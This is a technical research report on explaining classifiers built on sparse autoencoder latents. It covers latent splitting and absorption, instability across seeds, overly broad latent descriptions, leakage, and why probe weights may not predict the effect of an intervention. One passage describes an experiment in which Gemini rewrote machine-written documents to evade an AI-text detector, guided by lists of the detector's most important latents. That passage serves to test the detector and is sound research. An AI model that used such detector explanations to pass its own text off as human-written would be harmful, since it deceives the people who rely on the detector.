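Before the split, A ranks first by a wide margin. Afterwards, B outranks every part of A under either reference, although the classifier's output for every text is unchanged. The split does less harm to explanations of single texts, because wherever A is present, one of its parts still contributes 2 against a zero reference, more than B's 1.5.

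The classifier is unlikely to keep those weights, though. Under an L1 penalty, four weights of 2 cost four times as much as one, and each improves the predictions for only a quarter as many texts. Take a least-squares regression without an intercept whose target is 2 when A is present and 0 otherwise. If it minimises half the average squared error plus $\gamma$ times the sum of the absolute weights, a latent that is on in a share $p$ of texts gets the weight

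$$\beta = 2 - \frac{\gamma}{p}$$

or zero if this is negative. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the unsplit latent keeps a weight of 1.5, while all four parts get zero. The explanation would then omit A altogether, and correctly so, since this classifier no longer uses it.

Selecting latents before training has the same bias. Suppose concept A is active in 60% of positive texts and 20% of negative ones, and concept B in 30% and 10%. Kantamneni and colleagues ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the two classes, which would give A a score of 0.4 and B 0.2. If A splits evenly into four latents, each scores 0.1. A short list of latents may then include B and several weaker concepts but no part of A.

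### What absorption does to one explanation

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of increasing width on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

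A classifier on the wider SAE might predict whether a sentence is about a girl, with a weight of 2 on both the "female words" latent and the "Lily" latent. For the sentence "Lily sat down", only the "Lily" latent fires. The classifier gets the answer right, but the "female words" latent scores zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the sentence contains no female words.

Using the mean as the reference makes this worse. If the "female words" latent averages 0.3 in the training texts, its score for this sentence is −0.6, so the explanation counts a lack of female words as evidence against the right answer. If "Lily" was too rare in the training data for the classifier to give its latent a weight, the classifier will miss the sentence.

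The scores are still faithful to the classifier, which received a zero from the "female words" latent, but that zero does not mean the concept was absent. Maximum pooling offers some protection in longer texts, because the general latent can fire on a later "she". Classifiers that read only the last token lack this protection.

Absorption can also make ablation tests on the language model misleading. Ablating latent 6510 on the word "short" would change nothing because the latent is already off, but the model could still be using the first letter.

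### How much single latents miss

Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in hierarchies and some correlated. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features.

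These conditions favour SAEs in one respect, since every feature is a single direction, as the method assumes. But absorption probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, which makes a latent more likely to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they believe SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than there are features. They acknowledge not knowing how much hierarchy or correlation would be realistic. A classifier can also combine several latents, so it may lose less than a single latent does.

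Evidence from real models suggests that absorption is only part of the problem. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) started with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and inserted up to five adjectives, such as "yellow". In 200 such series, adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share rose with the number of adjectives.

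SAEs designed to prevent absorption showed broadly the same pattern, though they should have lost far fewer latents if absorption were the main cause. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that the adjectives' directions merely interfere with the noun's latents. The language model may instead represent the noun differently when it follows the adjective, in which case the SAE's latents should change too.

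The study counts latents as on or off, so it doesn't show how much a classifier's output would change. Losing many weak latents might barely affect the output. Still, two sentences that a reader considers nearly identical could get explanations based on rather different latents.

### Different latents from the same data

The latents available to an explanation also depend on the random seed used to initialise the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.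 Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One was described as "abbreviated country name" in US Supreme Court citations, and this description predicted its activations well. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Someone explaining a classifier of legal texts might therefore cite the country-name latent with one seed and have no similar latent to cite with another.

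Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Their SAEs were half as wide as those on Pythia, and Paulo and Belrose had found that narrower SAEs share more latents. With the older L1 design, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the reconstructions were worse. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

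Standard quality tests can miss these differences. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 29% of latents strictly matched the reference in one Gemma 2 2B setup. More data did not consistently reduce absorption.

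These percentages count every latent equally, but a classifier puts most of its weight on the useful ones. Since stable latents carry most of the information needed for prediction, the top-ranked latents in an explanation may recur more often than average. None of these studies tested this by retraining a classifier on each SAE.

### Summing over a group

For a linear classifier, adding the contributions of A's four parts restores the original ranking exactly. With a zero reference, the group averages 0.8, the same as the unsplit latent. A mean reference requires adding the signed scores within each text before taking magnitudes, which gives the correct 0.96. Adding the four average magnitudes instead gives 1.44.

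The sum of the split latents' contributions describes the classifier at hand, which may differ from one trained on an unsplit latent. For example, a text often contains both commas and question marks, even though they never share a token. Under maximum pooling, the comma latent and the question mark latent can then contribute 2 each, for a total of 4, whereas a single punctuation latent would contribute only 2.

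Finding the group is harder than adding up its scores. Correlation between activations doesn't identify it here, because the four parts of A have a correlation of −0.11 with one another. Similarity between decoder directions is a better clue to splitting but a weak clue to absorption. Latent 1085, for example, has a similarity of only 0.12, and a threshold low enough to include it would probably include many unrelated latents.

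Some researchers instead call one latent the parent of another if it fires nearly every time the other does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule also pairs unrelated latents. The rule placed a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" under one for time expressions such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent also fired weakly on the political words. A latent that fired on 20% of all tokens became the parent of many others despite having no clear meaning. The rule also can't detect full absorption, in which the general latent never fires when the specific one does.

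Cao and colleagues also train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the specific latent fires, and require the decoder directions of both latents to align with the probe's direction. This second condition ruled out the political latent. Grouping latents this way is more defensible than relying on co-activation alone, but it requires a probe for every candidate pair.

Chanin and colleagues offer a simpler test that requires labels for the concept. They predict the concept from its best latent, then add others one at a time, and count a latent as part of the split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter "L", the second latent raised the score by about 0.08. A latent that has absorbed a single word raises it too little to count, so the group of split latents would still omit the one for "short".

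Even correctly grouped latents may not need separate names. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe "incoherent splitting", in which two latents divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary, for instance by each firing on a random half of mathematical terms. Each latent looks fine by itself, so detecting the split requires comparing their example texts side by side. It is then better to report "mathematics" with the summed score than to invent a distinction between the two.

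### Nested SAEs

Changing how the SAE trains can prevent much of the problem. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, minimise the reconstruction error for several widths at once:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. In their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536, so the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every text on their own. If a "female words" latent is among them and the "Lily" latent comes later, the error of this reconstruction would increase if the "female words" latent didn't fire on "Lily".

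On the first-letter task, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. These drawbacks seem small for anyone who wants explanations.

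Nested SAEs also produced the score of 0.88 on SynthSAEBench, so they still miss a good deal. When general and specific latents fire together, they become correlated, and the classifier may divide weight between them arbitrarily. Group sums therefore remain useful. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that the same latents will recur in another training run.

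### Repeating the explanation with another SAE

The most direct check is to retrain the classifier on latents from an SAE with a different seed or width and compare the explanations. Every SAE orders its latents differently, so they cannot be compared by index, but they can be matched by decoder direction or compared by group. If "insults" ranks first in both explanations but is represented by different latents, the concept is safe to report but the individual latents are not. If the concept appears in only one explanation, the explanation depends on the SAE.

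Explanations from SAEs of different widths need a more lenient comparison. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a third of the latents in an SAE twice as wide represented new concepts. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller SAE's latents. So if an explanation changes from "punctuation" to "commas" in a wider SAE, the two explanations don't contradict each other.

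The second SAE should have been initialised with a different random seed, but SAEs in published collections sometimes share one. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's researchers that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them may partly reflect their shared initialisation. *Aligned Training* (2026) likewise argues that the Archetypal SAE, a design that seemed unusually stable, owed its stability to shared initialisation.

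## Checking what the latents are said to mean

An explanation may be wrong about what its latents respond to even if it recurs with a second SAE. A language model wrote the latent descriptions from only a small sample of text for each latent, and the usual ways of scoring descriptions miss a common kind of error.

### How researchers write and score descriptions

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published tests of how best to write and score descriptions of latents. When EleutherAI gave the language model only the snippets that activated a latent most strongly, the descriptions it wrote were too narrow. The descriptions predicted the latent's behaviour better when the snippets covered its whole range of activation.

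Researchers then give the description to a language model, the scorer. In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. Detection takes less compute because the scorer only has to pick out the snippets that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some snippets have the wrong tokens marked, and the scorer has to find the snippets that are marked correctly. In generation, a language model writes new snippets from the description, and the score depends on how many activate the latent.

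*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines reached 0.87 on automated scoring of latent descriptions, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. So a high score is not evidence that training found a concept the language model uses.

### Recall and precision

A description can fail in two ways, and each has its own measure:

$$\text{description recall} = P(\text{description fits} \mid \text{latent fires})$$

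$$\text{description precision} = P(\text{latent fires} \mid \text{description fits})$$

Papers that treat the latent as a detector for a concept swap the terms precision and recall. Their "precision" is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, which is description recall in this report. Their "recall" or "sensitivity" is description precision. F1 is the same under both conventions.

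EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but low precision, because the latent does not fire on most uses of the word. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but does not cover the firings after "won't".

The usual tests favour the broad description. EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 snippets that activate the latent and 20 random ones that don't. If "stop" occurs in one snippet in a thousand, the random ones will almost never contain it, so a scorer using the broad description will rarely make a mistake. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also find that descriptions tend to be too broad, and that they don't account for latents with several unrelated meanings. They propose testing each description on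 sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent.

A broad description of a latent can mislead readers by seeming more accurate than it is. If 200 of 1,000 texts contain some concept, and the latent fires on 80 of those and on 4 others, then describing the latent by that concept gives a recall of about 0.95 (80 of 84) and a precision of 0.4 (80 of 200). Someone reading explanations of the form "flagged because this latent fired" sees only the 84 texts on which it fired, and comes to trust the description because it fits nearly all of them. But the claim that the classifier reacts to this concept is wrong for 120 of the 200 texts that contain it.

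If an explanation lists five such latents and their errors are independent, the probability that all five descriptions fit the text is $0.95^5$, or about 0.77. But if someone writes a new text containing all five concepts, the probability that all five latents fire is only $0.4^5$, or about 0.01. The explanation therefore describes the original text fairly well but is nearly useless for predicting how the classifier will treat the new one.

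### Precision in practice

A precision of 0.4 is a reasonable assumption. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) tested descriptions of Gemma 2 9B latents by having a language model write texts from them and checking whether the latents fired. With the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, the success rate was 21% at one layer and 28% at another. With descriptions written by GPT-5, it rose to 39% and 49%. These are rough estimates of precision, because the texts a language model writes may differ from those a classifier receives.

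Two of their cases show how the descriptions fail. Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development or programming instructions, but it didn't fire on a text about HTML buttons. It responds to the programming language Dart, and fired strongly on a text about Dart's core library. GPT-5 described another latent as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s". That latent didn't fire on "checks", "signs" or "sends", but did fire on a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates".

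He and colleagues trained a model to write better descriptions by rewarding those whose generated texts activated the latent most strongly. Its success rates on Gemma 2 9B were 46% and 55%. For one latent, replacing "HTML tags and their attributes" with a description of the superscript tags raised the success rate from 0 to 100%. But the reward depends on the strongest activation, not on whether the description covers everything that activates the latent, so it could favour descriptions that are too narrow.

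Sometimes the problem is the latent rather than its description, so rewording the description will not help. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 snippets on which a latent fired, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new snippets, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who did not know which snippets were which, judged 79% of the snippets that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

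That is only about 6% of the well-described latents, but the true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of the latents they sampled, including rare ones and those that needed a long context to fire. The latents that remained may have been simpler. They also found that wider SAEs had less reliable latents on average. When they added the automatic descriptions to the prompt, the new snippets became less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

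### Telling a bad description from a bad latent

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, the tool behind the idea of incoherent splitting, to sort such failures by cause. Three experts used it on the 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each judged between 45% and 51% of the latents to be well explained and divided the rest among four types of failure:

| Failure | What is wrong | Number of latents, by expert |
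|---|---|---|
| Noisy activation | The latent fires on snippets with no common pattern | 7,123 to 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The description omits a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 to 1,187 |
| Missed context | The description omits a shared topic, domain or tone | 243 to 731 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 18 to 57 |

These failures need different remedies. A better description can fix missed syntax or context. A noisy latent has no consistent pattern to describe, so it's better to drop it from the classifier or train a new SAE. In one case of incoherent splitting, one of the experts found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different latent.

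Description scores were poor at identifying noisy latents. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, the thresholds classed 58% of the noisy latents in their reference set as well explained. A classifier that keeps only high-scoring latents may therefore still contain many with no clear meaning.

The counts in the table are less reliable than they look. Each expert labelled only about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those labels to the other 16,000. The classifier's labels matched the reference set poorly, with an average F1 across the categories of 0.23 to 0.29. All three experts still found noise to be by far the most common failure, and that conclusion doesn't depend on labelling individual latents correctly.

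### Explanations from an AI-text detector

Dugan and colleagues' detector of machine-written text is the fullest attempt so far to build a classifier only from latents with good descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a description of each latent from ten documents, then used only that description to estimate how strongly the latent fired on 50 others. The description score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual activations. The main version of the detector keeps latents that score above 0.7. On peer reviews, with unmodified Gemma Scope SAEs, about 22,000 of 65,000 latents passed.

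Dugan and colleagues set the L1 penalty of their logistic regression so that between 30 and 100 latents would contribute to the verdict on a typical document, few enough for a person to read. They trained the classifier on a large collection of human texts and texts from 41 language models, then tested it on similar texts and on new collections. These are the F1 scores on the similar texts and on one of the new collections:

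| Detector | Similar texts | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned as a detector | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Latents of the fine-tuned Gemma | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Latents of ordinary Gemma, SAEs trained further on the detection texts | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Latents of ordinary Gemma, SAEs unchanged | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Style features such as punctuation and parts of speech | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Latents from the ordinary model generalised to new texts much better than the fine-tuned network did. The comparison includes no raw-activation probe on the ordinary model, so it doesn't contradict the finding that latents rarely beat such probes. The advantage may come from not fine-tuning Gemma. On the new collection, removing poorly described latents didn't reduce F1 for the SAEs that were trained further, but reduced it from 0.89 to 0.81 for the unchanged SAEs.

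The detector lists latents for each verdict, and shows the tokens on which each latent fired and how often it fired in human and machine-written training texts. On peer reviews, where every trained detector was almost perfect, these lists show how easy the task was. A latent described as responding to an opening square bracket fired in 7 human reviews and 22,541 written by Llama. Another, described as responding to a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop, fired in 45,779 human reviews and 30 machine-written ones. Dugan and colleagues argue that a consistent formatting habit may be legitimate evidence of machine authorship, and that whoever runs the detector should decide case by case. That seems reasonable if the description of the habit is accurate.

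The researchers tested the latents' descriptions by editing texts. They gave Gemini a document and the description of one active latent, and Gemini paraphrased the document to remove only what the description mentioned. They then compared the resulting change in the classifier's logit with the latent's importance score, which is the change in the logit when that latent is set to zero in the classifier's input. Across latents, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for general texts. The correlation was higher for latents with better descriptions. In one peer-review detector, it rose from 0.78 for the quarter of latents with the lowest-scoring descriptions to 0.87 for the quarter with the highest-scoring ones.

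Dugan and colleagues expect the two changes to be equal if the explanations are faithful, but an edit to a text also affects other latents. For a linear classifier, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta s = \beta_i\,\Delta h_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\beta_j\,\Delta h_j$$

and the importance score covers only the part due to latent $i$. For a latent described as responding to capitalised words, switching it off lowered the logit by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered it by 1.60, so most of the effect came through other latents. The edit can also fail. Paraphrasing to remove "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes" changed that latent's activation by about 1% of its usual value, so the resulting logit was no test of the description.

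More importantly, removing a concept can't show that a description is too broad. If a latent described as firing on "stop" fires only when the word follows "don't", deleting every "stop" switches it off just as reliably as deleting only those after "don't". Like reading explanations, the paraphrase test starts from texts on which the latent fires, so it provides little evidence about the description's precision.

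Dugan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their descriptions have high precision as well as high recall, although they acknowledge in their limitations section that such descriptions are systematically broad. In an informal check, they asked language models to turn some of the descriptions into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns, and compared the matches with the latent's firings. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. They do not report the sample size, and the method suits latents for particular words or punctuation marks, which are the easiest to describe. Descriptions of tone or topic may well do worse.

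Precision also depends on the texts used to measure it. Dugan and colleagues imagine a latent that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs without "Hello" in the data, the description "the word 'Tom'" gets a perfect score, and the error appears only when the detector runs on other texts.

A last experiment tested whether the listed latents together account for the verdicts. Gemini rewrote machine-written documents to pass as human, using either general instructions or a list of the latents that contributed most. A plain request for a more human style changed at most 8.7% of verdicts. Three rounds with the lists changed at least 60% for most detectors, but only about 22% for one peer-review detector. The lists evidently contain useful information, but the prompt also included the passages where each latent fired most strongly, and Gemini could have rewritten those passages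 without using the descriptions.

### What the strength of a latent can reveal

Another problem is that the description of the latent for capitalised words is incomplete. Almost every text contains capitalised words, so their presence can't separate human-written from machine-written texts. Either the latent fires on only some capitalised words, or the classifier relies on how strongly it fires.

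Researchers call this leakage, and have studied it mainly in concept-bottleneck models. These models first predict human concepts, such as the grade of a tumour, from the input, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the concept scores are continuous, training can hide information about spread in the exact value of the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

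Formally, a concept score $\hat c_i$ leaks information about the label $y$ if

$$I(\hat c_i;\,y) > I(c_i;\,y)$$

where $c_i$ is the true concept and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In a small experiment, Parisini and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least one of two concepts was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the score for one concept came to resemble the label more than the concept. Leakage was impossible when they trained the concept predictor separately and rounded its scores to 0 or 1.

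This is less likely with an SAE trained on an ordinary language model, because its training doesn't involve the class labels. The classifier can still use any link between how strongly a latent fires and the label. The risk is greater for latents of a fine-tuned detector, because fine-tuning has shaped the activations to predict the label. A latent described as responding to capitalised words could then fire more strongly wherever the network has detected other signs of machine authorship.

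*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives direct evidence that a latent's meaning varies with its strength. It showed Llama 3.1 70B five snippets that all activated the same latent, four at one strength and one at another, and asked which was the odd one out. When four came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If most latents had a single meaning and were simply on or off, the snippets would have been indistinguishable. Llama did no better than chance when the four snippets were weak ones, so strength doesn't act as a simple scale of intensity either. The latents came from a very small language model, however.

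*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not a fault, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. In a test on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed inputs reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for a species, close to the 4.5 shared by two models without leakage that differed only in their random seeds.

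This result depended on training the model to give the right answer when the true concept values replaced its own predictions. Without that training, the overlap fell to 2.0. Similar weights also don't make the concepts a sufficient explanation, since the unnamed inputs must account for much of the gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial but still considers them useful.

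The argument applies only partly to classifiers on latents. In what the paper calls benign leakage, the additional information is separate from the concept, so either can be changed without affecting the other. This is true of the SAE's residual when it is added to the classifier as an explicitly unnamed input, but not of a latent whose strength carries information missing from its description, because a single number then represents both the concept and the additional information.

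An on/off check shows how much a classifier depends on how strongly its latents fire, rather than just on whether they fire. It replaces every nonzero activation of a latent with that latent's average nonzero activation, then measures the classifier's accuracy again. The weights stay the same, because retraining on the on/off values would test a different classifier. If accuracy barely changes, the descriptions of the latents don't need to mention strength. If it falls sharply, an explanation that says only which latents fired leaves out much of the reason for the classifier's verdicts.

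Even a latent's on/off values can carry information that its description leaves out. For example, a latent described as "questions" might fire on 40% of the texts that contain a question, and nearly all the texts it fires on might be machine-written. A classifier can then use the latent to detect machine authorship, although questions are equally common in human texts. A researcher can test for this by having a language model judge whether each text contains a question, then training a classifier on those judgements instead of the latents. If accuracy drops sharply, the latents carry information missing from their descriptions. Paulo and Belrose mention an earlier attempt at something similar inside a language model, which replaced real activations with predicted ones and had mostly negative results.

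### Testing descriptions on the task's own texts

Published description scores come from general collections of text, so analysts should measure recall and precision again on the texts that the classifier will handle. They should also read a latent's snippets before its description. One of the three experts who used DECODE read the suggested descriptions first and later had to reverse three judgements, while the two who started with the snippets did not have this problem.

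Measuring recall requires a sample of texts on which the latent fires, at all strengths, and someone to judge whether the description fits each one. Measuring precision also requires texts on which the latent does not fire. In the example with 1,000 texts, the latent is off in 916. If a judge examines 100 of those at random and finds the concept in 13, about 119 of the 916 contain it, which gives a precision of $80/(80+119)$, or 0.4. An estimate from so small a sample is rough, but it is enough to easily distinguish 0.4 from 0.95.

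A random sample may contain no examples of a rare concept. The analyst then needs near misses, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi propose finding them by searching for similar sentences. EleutherAI suggests using snippets that activate latents with similar decoder directions. Near misses show where the description needs narrowing, but they should not be included in the estimate of precision because they are chosen to be difficult.

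An analyst who wants to learn about the texts rather than explain a classifier can label the texts for the concept directly, as Peng and colleagues advise. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to find differences between the answers of several AI models. They wrote new descriptions for the 200 latents that differed most, turned these descriptions into hypotheses, and had a language model check each hypothesis on every answer. They concluded that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

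Explaining a classifier also requires editing texts. This involves removing the concept from some texts, adding it to others, and recording the latent's activation, the logit, and the part of the logit's change that came through other latents. A control edit of similar length that leaves the concept alone shows how much the logit moves from rewriting alone. If removing the concept switches the latent off but the logit hardly falls, other latents have offset the change, and the classifier does not depend on the concept in the way the explanation implies. If the latent stays on, researchers need to check that the edit removed the concept before concluding that the latent's description is wrong.

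Adding the concept to text is the more demanding test, because it can expose a description that is too broad. It also helps to add words that often accompany the concept without adding the concept itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for latents that supposedly respond to reasoning, because they suspect these latents respond to words that often accompany reasoning. They insert such words into other text and also have a language model look for counterexamples. For the latent described as "the word 'thorough'", an analyst could insert the word into human-written reviews in several ways. If the latent activates on "a thorough evaluation" but not on "the authors were thorough", the description should mention praise for the evaluation, and the analyst should then test whether "a careful evaluation" activates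 it too.

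## Why classifier weights need not predict the effect of an intervention

Editing texts can show what a latent responds to, but not whether the language model uses it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by how useful their activations were for predicting the model's answer probabilities on questions of this kind. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this removed a vector only a quarter as long.

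They picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration. But the ranking, like a classifier's weights, was based on how activations vary with some other quantity across texts. Guo and colleagues ask when such evidence can predict the effect of an intervention.

### Two predictions for the same edit

Let $H$ be the language model's activations at one layer for all tokens of a prompt, and let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Steering adds the same vector for every prompt, while ablating a latent subtracts its activation times its decoder direction, so the edit differs between prompts.

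For a small edit, the output changes by approximately the edit multiplied by the gradient of $F$. Averaging over prompts gives the first-order effect:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the language model per prompt. For an ablation, $\alpha$ is the negative of the average gradient-times-input score, but the gradient comes from the language model's later layers instead of the classifier.

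A fitted probe offers another prediction. Let $S$ be the last token's activation vector projected onto the latent's decoder direction. A linear regression of the output on $S$ has a slope $\beta$, and the probe implies a change of

$$\rho = \beta\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{change in } S]$$

For example, if the output rises by 0.5 across prompts for each unit of $S$, and steering raises $S$ by 2, the probe implies that the output will rise by 1.

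### Two coordinates that always agree

Suppose a layer has only two activations and they are always equal, so $H = (X, X)$. The later layers use only the second, so $F(H) = x_2$. A probe trained on the first coordinate gets a slope of 1, because the output rises by 1 whenever $x_1$ does. If we steer by adding 1 to the first coordinate, the activations become $(X+1, X)$ and the output is still $X$, even though the probe's slope implies a change of 1.

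This is the same problem as with the duplicate latents A and B, but here the duplicates are inside the language model. More prompts would not solve it, because the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ all output $X$ on every natural prompt. Yet adding 1 to the first coordinate changes their outputs by 1, 0 and 5, respectively.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version. Take the differences between all activations that natural prompts produce, and let $V$ be the set of directions one can build from those differences. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and one natural activation $x_1$, and define

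$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

On every natural prompt, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so $F_\zeta$ equals $F$. Every correlation, classifier weight and knockoff statistic computed from those prompts is therefore the same for both functions. But the first-order effect of the edit differs between them by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If $\bar u$ has any component outside $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to give this effect any value, positive or negative.

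The proof assumes that nothing else is known about $F$. When a language model's weights are available, its gradients provide the missing information, which even the best classifier trained on saved activations lacks.

How often an edit leaves $V$ depends on how varied the prompts are. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside that span. This result is little evidence of what a very large collection of prompts would cover, and they make no claim about that.

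### Three sources of the gap

Even when the edit stays within $V$, the probe can be wrong. With $\gamma$ for the average gradient, Guo and colleagues show that the gap is exactly

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ comes from curvature. A probe fits one straight line across prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. If the probe and the edit involve the same single coordinate,

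$$s = (\beta - \gamma)\,\bar u$$

This is zero if the output is linear in the activations. It is also zero if the activations are normally distributed, but a normal distribution describes sparse latents poorly.

The term $c$ comes from omitted variables:

$$c = (v - \bar u)\cdot\gamma$$

Here $v$ is the change in all activations that usually accompanies a change in $S$ as large as the edit's. It is Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern, scaled to the edit. In the example above, $v = (1, 1)$ because both coordinates normally move together, while $\bar u = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma = (0, 1)$, so $c = 1$. The second coordinate's effect is wrongly attributed to the first in the probe. The omitted variable can also be the same latent at another token.

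The term $e$ appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together:

$$e = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar u)\cdot(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]$$

Steering applies the same edit everywhere, so $e$ is zero. Ablation makes a large edit where the latent fires strongly and none where it is off. If the model is also more sensitive where the latent fires, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives the wrong estimate of ablation's average effect.

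Guo and colleagues illustrate each term with a small example. The last column shows the actual average change in the output from applying the whole edit.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe implies | First-order effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
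| Edit varies with sensitivity | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe happens to predict the effect of full ablation correctly, while the gradient predicts twice the actual effect. The equation for the gap treats the first-order effect as the standard, but that effect is only an approximation. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it predicts the effect of ablation better than the probe does in a real language model.

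### Probes and gradients against real interventions

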